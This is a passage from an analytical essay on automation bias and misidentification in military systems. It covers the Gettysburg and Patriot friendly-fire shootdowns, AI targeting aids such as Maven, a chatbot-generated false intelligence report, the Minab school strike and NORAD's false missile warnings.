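The Gettysburg had recently received new combat-system software, and some early reports blamed it. Three days after the shootdown, *Cruiser Crew Using New Systems for First Time Likely Launched 'Friendly Fire'* (Haughey, 2024) reported that the crew had been using a newly upgraded $600 million system for the first time in live action. But the ship had completed a successful missile intercept with the updated software in 2024, according to a statement quoted in Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*. Such a test shows that the ship can hit a target, but not that it can tell returning jets from missiles when IFF is failing.

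In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, accused the Navy of rushing out the program that connects IFF to the rest of Aegis and of not telling the ship about serious faults in it. Three kinds of message sometimes got stuck in the program: Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar emissions.

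By Eyer's account, one operator received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. The ship then reduced its radar coverage, and when it detected the jet again, somebody identified it as a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message never got through. If this is right, crew members identified the jet correctly twice, but the identification was lost both times. But Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings. The investigation supports him on the IFF and Link 16 problems, but the rest is uncertain.

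A Navy officer told The War Zone's reporter and others that the IFF interoperability fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". This is strong evidence that Aegis software contributed to the shootdown. It also weakens the case that the Gettysburg's modernisation was to blame, because a fleet-wide fault could have existed without it. Only Eyer's account links the fault directly to the program delivered to the ship. Unfamiliarity with the new system may have made the crew slower to recognise the problem, but the seven days with the strike group and the incomplete handover are better documented.

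### Where automation bias fits, and where it does not

On the Vincennes, the coordinator and the air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on their consoles, but Rogers acted on a spoken report that contradicted it. The crew relied too little on the machine in that respect. They also gave too much weight to a single IFF reading, even though the IFF record attached to the track disagreed with it. This resembles automation bias leading to a commission error, but it is not a clear example, because the identification supervisor was working during a gun battle and may not have realised that his panel was still querying the airfield.

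The Gettysburg's team relied on its displays more than their accuracy warranted. Whether that was automation bias depends on what else the operators could have checked. The investigators referred to "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly, but other people in the strike group had some of that information. The software showed the jets as unknown and did not recommend treating them as missiles. The team drew that conclusion itself. Even operators who trusted a normal IFF system only as much as it deserved could have made the same mistake that night.

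The Gettysburg's IFF had been unreliable for weeks. Unreliability made operators more watchful in the complacency experiments, but it could do the same on the Gettysburg only if the operators had seen the failures or heard about them. A warning at the change of watch would have given the new team a reason to call the carrier before treating an unknown contact as a missile. On the Vincennes, a glance at the altitude readout would have shown that the report of a descent was false.

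## Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003

The displays on the Gettysburg labelled two friendly jets "unknown", and people concluded that they were missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot software itself classified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as incoming missiles. Patriot batteries fired at both, killing three airmen. Automation bias fits these cases better than the naval ones, but it leaves much unexplained, because the crews had little reliable evidence that the label was wrong.

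### How Patriot classified a track

Patriot's software classified tracks by their flight profile and other features, including whether the object answered an IFF query. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British inquiry, describes the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, as very broad, covering the many types available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew saw the software's classification as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

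In automatic mode, Patriot fired unless an operator stopped it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. He writes that Safeguard suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, whereas Patriot worked lower down, where the air was more crowded and objects were harder to identify. Automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

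When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and launched. The Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

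The crew's IFF check gave them less new information than it seemed to. The software would not have classified the Tornado as a missile if the aircraft had sent a valid encrypted reply, so the classification already depended partly on the lack of one. Querying the aircraft again could confirm that it was not replying, but could not show why.

The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment answered any query during the mission. The airmen could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF if they had known that theirs was broken.

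The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

Better communications might have helped more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

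The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", which here means cut off from other units. Breaking Defense writes that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile. Both could be true if the battery was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles.

The sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The British board put it at about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The British figure seems more reliable, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The difference matters because the board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

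US investigators decided that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). They found no negligence.

### The F-16 and the count of engagements

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The battery did not launch anything, but the pilot took it for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. *Machine Failing* describes the battery as destroyed, while the U.S. Army (2004) mentions only that nobody was killed or hurt. Pilots already disliked flying near Patriots because the radars often locked on to them.

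The F-16 incident also explains why published totals differ. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, nine against missiles and two against allied aircraft, so 18% were friendly fire. *Machine Failing* counts 12, three of them (25%) friendly fire. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) also reports that Patriot attacked friendly targets in three of 12 cases. Eleven is the better figure for decisions to fire Patriots, because in the twelfth case the American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot. Neither total is the number of interceptors launched, since the battery that shot down the F/A-18 launched two.

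### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. As the reports reinforced one another, the staff became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

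According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher therefore fired as soon as it was ready, and Lieutenant Nathan White died in his aircraft.

The Post writes that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. But according to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version. NBC also reports that the staff violated the procedures for obtaining that status.

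### How two radars can create a missile

Hawley attributes the false track to interference between radars. The MIT professor Theodore Postol worked out how this could happen in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. If a second radar of the same type is tracking the same aircraft, the first may receive the second's pulses off the aircraft and treat them as its own. It then shows a ghost at the wrong distance:

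range error = (c × Δt + ΔR) / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, Δt is how much later the second radar transmits, and ΔR is how much farther it is from the aircraft. If the second radar transmits 20 microseconds later and is 4 km farther away, the ghost appears (6 km + 4 km) / 2 = 5 km beyond the aircraft. If the timing gap then shrinks by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost seems to approach 1,500 m/s faster than the aircraft does, which is fast enough for a ballistic missile.

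Postol's title calls his explanation "an informed guess". The mechanism he proposes would explain why crews saw so many false tracks when batteries were close together. It does not apply to the Tornado, because that aircraft's own flight profile met the criteria for a missile.

It would also weaken the evidence that persuaded the command centre, which was the agreement between two radars. With the illustrative error rates used earlier for Patriot, a single alarm is true about 20% of the time. A second alarm from a radar that errs independently would raise the odds of a real threat to (1 / 4,000) × 990 × 990, or about 245 to 1, a probability of over 99%. If the same interference caused both alarms, the probability would stay near 20%. The staff were right that agreement between radars is usually strong evidence, but they had no way to see that these two might share a fault.

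The ghost track also helps explain how an interceptor aimed at a nonexistent missile could hit an aircraft. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. Hawley believes the seeker searched for the missile, found nothing, and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

### Whether a sceptical crew could have known

Hawley traces both shootdowns to problems that began long before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the fault and operator training did not cover it. After 1991 the Army shortened training and put less experienced people at the consoles. Army investigators criticised the training for "rote drills", and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes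 an Army briefing as saying that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied".

Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training alone can keep them alert, because people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to act. He also considers an automated system to be fully automated in practice if its crew is inadequately trained.

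His evidence consists of investigation files, interviews and observation of training. He already had a theory when he came to the case, having warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the accidents. He did not measure how often crews accepted a false label compared with how often they rejected one.

Reports from the time suggest that crews rejected many false missile tracks. In *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television reporter who spent part of the war with the battalion describes repeated false tracks in the weeks before the invasion. He saw a contractor burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" because the supposed missile on the screen was a Navy F/A-18. When Iraq fired its first real missile, a soldier in another battery at first wondered whether it was another false track. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) puts the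 total in the hundreds and adds that crews had only unreliable mobile phones for checking tracks with other batteries. Patriot fired on allied aircraft only twice. This suggests that crews did not believe everything on their screens, although many of the false tracks may have disappeared quickly or threatened nothing, leaving crews with no decision to make.

According to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April looked unlike any earlier ghost. It had a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on the battery, and confirmation from other radars. An operator could have opened a page of track data to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of another battery saw the second F/A-18's symbol change to that of a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they examined the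 flight data first and held fire. They had more time because they were farther to the rear.

The next day, 15 missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot down White's aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs had left the battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for these events. The battalion's data recorders were broken, so nobody can check the account against recordings. If the account is accurate, a sceptical crew could have saved White, provided they had a few seconds to check the screen.

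*Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. This is convincing for the Tornado, where almost nothing in the van contradicted the label. The crew's only real option was to wait, but they could not know that waiting would change the label, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. The argument is too strong for the F/A-18, because operators could call up the speed data with a few keystrokes and another battery apparently used it.

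Faulty identification explains why both aircraft appeared as missiles. Deference to the machine helps explain why the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not use more of the minute they had to decide, and why the command centre treated agreement among radars as conclusive. Deference does not explain the launch at the F/A-18, because it happened before the tactical director had decided to fire.

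### What the standby order left out

The standby order required a human decision before launch, but because the system was in automatic mode, ordering the launchers from standby to ready had the same effect as ordering them to fire. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley called that hindsight, and Central Command took no disciplinary action.

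Commanders could have avoided the confusion by switching to semi-automatic mode, which requires a separate authorisation to fire. That would have delayed firing at a real missile by seconds, which is presumably why they left automatic mode on. A human control added to an automated system needs the same testing as new software, in every system mode and with crews who have practised giving the order and seen what it does.

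The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more allied aircraft in the war, but it also fired at nothing else, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile's flight is often too short to get permission to fire. Three weeks without an accident would also be weak evidence for the rule, because Patriot had made only two mistakes in tens of thousands of flights.

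### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to argue that two organisations can build opposite biases into similar machines. They write that the Army's default mode and drills encouraged operators to trust the system. The Navy relied more on human judgement, with several sailors helping to identify each track, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. They also cite a 1991 Navy training manual that warns of faulty IFF. In their account, the 2003 shootdowns resulted from the Army's approach and the Vincennes incident from the Navy's.

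The doctrines do differ, but the accidents are poor examples of the difference. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as civilian, but the official investigation does not support this. The Gettysburg's crew made their own judgement, as the Navy's approach intends, and still fired at two friendly jets. Investigators quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The two-person Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much the same problem.

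The Navy manual also has an instruction for when time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A Patriot crew following that instruction would have fired at the Tornado too. Nobody has published how many aircraft each service's crews correctly left alone, so we cannot tell from a handful of accidents which approach is safer. Both services were vulnerable when a friendly aircraft's reply did not get through and the crew could not find out why.

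### Changes to Patriot since 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and giving operators more control. It also recommended better links between air-defence systems, because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Without those links, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had more responsibility for deciding whether it was hostile, but little more information to base the decision on.

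The Army developed a new software version, PDB-6, to address many of the faults seen in the war. It also tried out a Fire Coordination Center, a larger battalion-level team modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis ship. Hawley observed the operational test and the training for it in 2005 and 2006. Lost connections, badly correlated tracks and simulated friendly fire were still "all-too-frequent", and Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than their training provided. The request to release the software mostly left these problems out.

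By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Air Force still held the authority to fire, and the Army had added oversight to engagement decisions. It also used scenarios like those of 2003 to teach crews to question Patriot's classifications. But it had not lengthened training much, crews still moved on before they became proficient, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

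*Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (Defense News, 2018) reported that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, had shown a redesigned operator display that year, the first new look in decades. According to DOT&E, the Army was training soldiers in 2019 on a command system that connects Patriot's radars with Sentinel radars, and it planned a user test for April 2020. A battery on such a network could consult other radars, which the battery that shot down the Tornado could not do. The network would protect against another false track like the one near Karbala only if its software could distinguish two independent detections from one fault that appears on two radars.

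## AI decision aids in intelligence and targeting

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and almost no evidence against the label on its screen. People who choose targets for planned air strikes usually have more time and evidence. A building does not move, and analysts can compare old and new photographs of it, search the web for its address or ask a colleague. Yet on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces apparently struck a school that their records still listed as a naval facility. US forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship that spring because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

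### What the software adds to targeting

Analysts often study a site years before a war and record it in a database of possible targets. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. A commander then decides whether to attack.

Palantir's Maven Smart System speeds up intelligence and targeting work. According to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), it analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. It can also suggest and rank targets and help planners choose munitions. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Albergotti writes that planners can now do in minutes what used to take hours or days.

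Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a team of 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. They describe a hundredfold saving in time, but the figure may refer to staff numbers, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

Each of these additions gives an error a new way to reach the commander.

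| Addition | How an error can enter | What the commander sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fused data | A years-old record joins this morning's imagery | One map on which both look current |
| Proposed targets | The software ranks a site that has the wrong label | A site near the top of a list |
| Drafted reports | A language model turns a guess into a statement | A finding in the usual format, without its source |
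| Speed | Staff have less time for each target | More proposals, with less checking behind each |

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, says that bad officers never questioned where their data came from, even before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

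A fast decision aid prevents people from checking targets only if commanders assign too few reviewers or won't wait for the results. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, US and Israeli forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. If a reviewer needed 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 63 people working eight hours each could finish in a day. They could also do most of it before the war started.

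### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the false report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how CNN's sources explained the mistake. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence, and produced the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated it.

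The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials took a closer look at the intelligence behind the report. They found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The second use of AI added no evidence but made the mistake harder to notice. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. This was a failure of shared meaning. The message arrived intact, but the commanders read a chatbot's inference as an analyst's finding. More readers could also have missed the error, because the report did not contain the evidence against it.

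All of this comes from four unnamed people, according to CNN as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them described the boarding preparations, and one of those two and a third person said that aircraft were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war is speculative, since nobody boarded the ship and nobody knows how China would have responded.

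The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, whose account The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear what prompted the late review, or whether the chatbot invented a fact or misread an ambiguous manifest entry.

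It is also not known whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A government system seems more likely, because a public chatbot should not have access to classified signals intelligence. But a government system would not necessarily have been more accurate. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not always fundamentally different from commercial products.

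Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The analyst probably trusted the chatbot too much, but this was automation bias in the strict sense only if information the analyst could have checked, such as the manifest, contradicted the answer. The commanders made a different mistake if they did not know that AI had produced the conclusion, because they were trusting what they took to be a colleague's work. Experiments such as the West Point study do not cover that situation, because the cadets knew when their advice came from an algorithm.

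None of the accounts suggests that the original intelligence was wrong, so the analyst's trust in the AI explains more of this case than bad data does. Orders may also have contributed, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy in January 2026 to speed up military use of AI and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". But nobody has reported that the analyst was in a hurry or under orders to use a chatbot. CNN found no single standard across the military for verifying what AI produces, a gap that proposals to certify decision aids would only partly fill. Its sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. If so, the military had reason to expect another one, and blaming one careless analyst would miss much of the problem.

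### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. According to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times, a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

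*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed the change at the building and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

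This was the simplest kind of interoperability failure, in which the data never arrive. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

Old records become a larger problem when software can work through them quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of listed sites change their use each year. The imagery of the school was reportedly seven years old, and after seven years the share of wrong records would be:

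1 − 0.99<sup>7</sup> ≈ 6.8%

In a list of 1,000 targets, 68 would be wrong. A program that read every record perfectly would still repeat all 68 errors, and a planning staff that once took weeks to reach them could now do so in a day.

Three sources told CNN that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is accurate, the officials overrode software that was right. The effect resembles algorithm aversion, but the reported motive was saving time, not distrust of the software.

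Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, was another chance for commanders to catch the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the target at Minab. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, so staff may have had too much to review.

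### Whether Maven or Claude chose the school

In March, officials mostly blamed people and old records. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cited a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets and that the compound had probably been on a list for years.

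Later reports described a larger role for the software. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review also told Bloomberg that old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. This account of the review comes secondhand from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an article in a partisan newsletter. Its headline goes further than the findings it describes, which list AI as only one of several causes.

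The March and September accounts can both be true. Maven could have taken an old entry from the target list and recommended it for the first day's strikes. In that case, people would have made the error, and the software would have made a strike based on it more likely. Overreliance would mean that staff treated Maven's recommendation as a sign that somebody had recently checked the site.

Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir's statement is compatible with Bloomberg's report if "fault" means a malfunction, because software that recommends a mislabelled site may be working as designed.

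Claude's role is even less certain. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. The retired general David Petraeus also said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though that would not establish what the person checked.

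The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

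Central Command tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating writes that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

These changes could help a good deal if the new review uses independent sources. A search of public maps or websites would probably have found the school, whereas rechecking the same database and old photographs would have repeated the error. The upgrade would achieve little if commanders could dismiss its warnings as easily as they reportedly dismissed the earlier alerts.

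Bad data has the most support of the possible causes, because nearly every account mentions it. The reports of ignored alerts are serious evidence that orders rewarding speed were a cause, though they depend on three unnamed sources. The evidence that operators trusted Maven too much is weaker, and will remain so until the Pentagon publishes what they saw on their screens and how long they looked at it.

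### Two accounts of Lavender

Israel's military used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected members of Hamas. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that in the early days of the war, the personnel who were supposed to check Lavender's choices often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues write that the claim that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, an operator who approved a name above the accepted level was following policy.

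The number of mistakes is not enough to tell whether operators are checking the system's output. Suppose the system names 1,000 people and 10% of the names are wrong. If operators approve every name, 100 people become targets by mistake. Operators who catch half the errors would reduce that to 50. But a commander could also get 50 mistakes per 1,000 names by accepting only a 5% error rate from the system, even if operators checked nothing. The system would probably propose fewer names under the stricter rule, so a commander might resist it.

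Both accounts may be partly right. Commanders may have set a permissive level, and operators may have treated it as permission not to look further. To judge how much each account explains, an investigator would need to know how many names operators rejected, what evidence they opened, and whether their superiors discouraged rejections. *Black Box Warfare* found no evidence of automation bias in experiments with Israeli personnel, but the participants were judging hypothetical strikes, not working through a long list in the first weeks of a war.

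If Kahn and colleagues are right, responsibility moves from the operators to the commanders who accepted the error rate. More training against automation bias would not have changed that rate. The rate also measures only whether the system named the right people, not whether others would die in the strike.

### Evidence that the aids help

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI planning aids in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Staff and software received the same simulated battle problems and proposed courses of action. According to results an Air Force general presented that September, the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, and the human team produced three in about 16 minutes. The general warned that not all of the software's options were viable.

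A later round addressed that weakness. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best program's recommendations were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options from human staff, who took an average of 19 minutes. This large advantage in both quality and speed counts against the assumption that human plans are the safe standard and an aid can only do worse. But the comparison was between the best program and typical human performance, and a military buying the software might not get the best program.

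DASH tested how well software plans with the information it receives, not whether it can detect that the information is seven years out of date. The errors at Minab and in the report on the Chinese ship began before anyone compared courses of action. Even if 97% of recommendations were sound, a list of 1,000 would contain 30 unsound ones. Volunteers in the complacency experiments missed most failures under similar conditions, when the aid was consistently reliable and they had other tasks to do.

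AI could also catch errors that people make. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to overlook the school, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up. This is plausible, and Central Command's expanded use of AI for verification relies on the same reasoning. However, an advanced decision aid was already in use alongside an old target database on the first day of the war, and nobody had set up the software to run that search and stop the strike.

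There is less evidence about results in war. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, but this does not prove that the AI was responsible, because the number of strikes and the rules governing them can change at the same time. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If commanders judge an aid by the number of targets it helps them strike, a check that removes a school from the target list makes the aid look less effective.

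## Nuclear warning and command systems

Staff who plan an air strike can usually wait a day for another check on a target, but officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes. In 1979 and 1980, new computers at the main US warning centre gave false warnings of Soviet attacks. Officers recognised the errors largely because they could also see what the satellites and radars were detecting. The case for putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) depends a good deal on whether officers would still be able to check its warnings against that sensor data.

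### From a sensor to the President

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described the warning system then in use for the US Senate. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then detected the missile itself. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so a natural hot spot that a satellite registers as a rocket motor will not normally appear on radar.

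The data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, its backup, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts.

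Officers assessed possible threats through a series of conference calls. Duty officers examined the data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the President, but nobody had ever called one. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, almost seven a day, another 147 about possible threats, and four threat assessment conferences.

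A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less. Postol (2022) estimates that Russian leaders would have seven or eight minutes' warning of a US submarine-launched missile. If their officers needed six minutes to decide whether the alarm was real, as US officers did in November 1979, the leaders would have a minute or two left to choose a response.

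The current U.S. nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) network may contain about 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Pentagon is replacing many of them.

### Test data in the live system, November 1979

NORAD spent the 1970s replacing its computers under the 427M programme. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) attributes much of the programme's trouble to a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs that NORAD must use standard military command computers, which were not designed for real-time work. NORAD spent nearly a quarter of its software resources on making the standard software work in real time, and it had to postpone 49 warning requirements. The Air Force accepted the system in September 1979 even though GAO had alerted it to serious problems.

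On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack meant for testing the 427M software appeared on the live displays at NORAD and the other command posts. Ten fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without the President aboard. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents.

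After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

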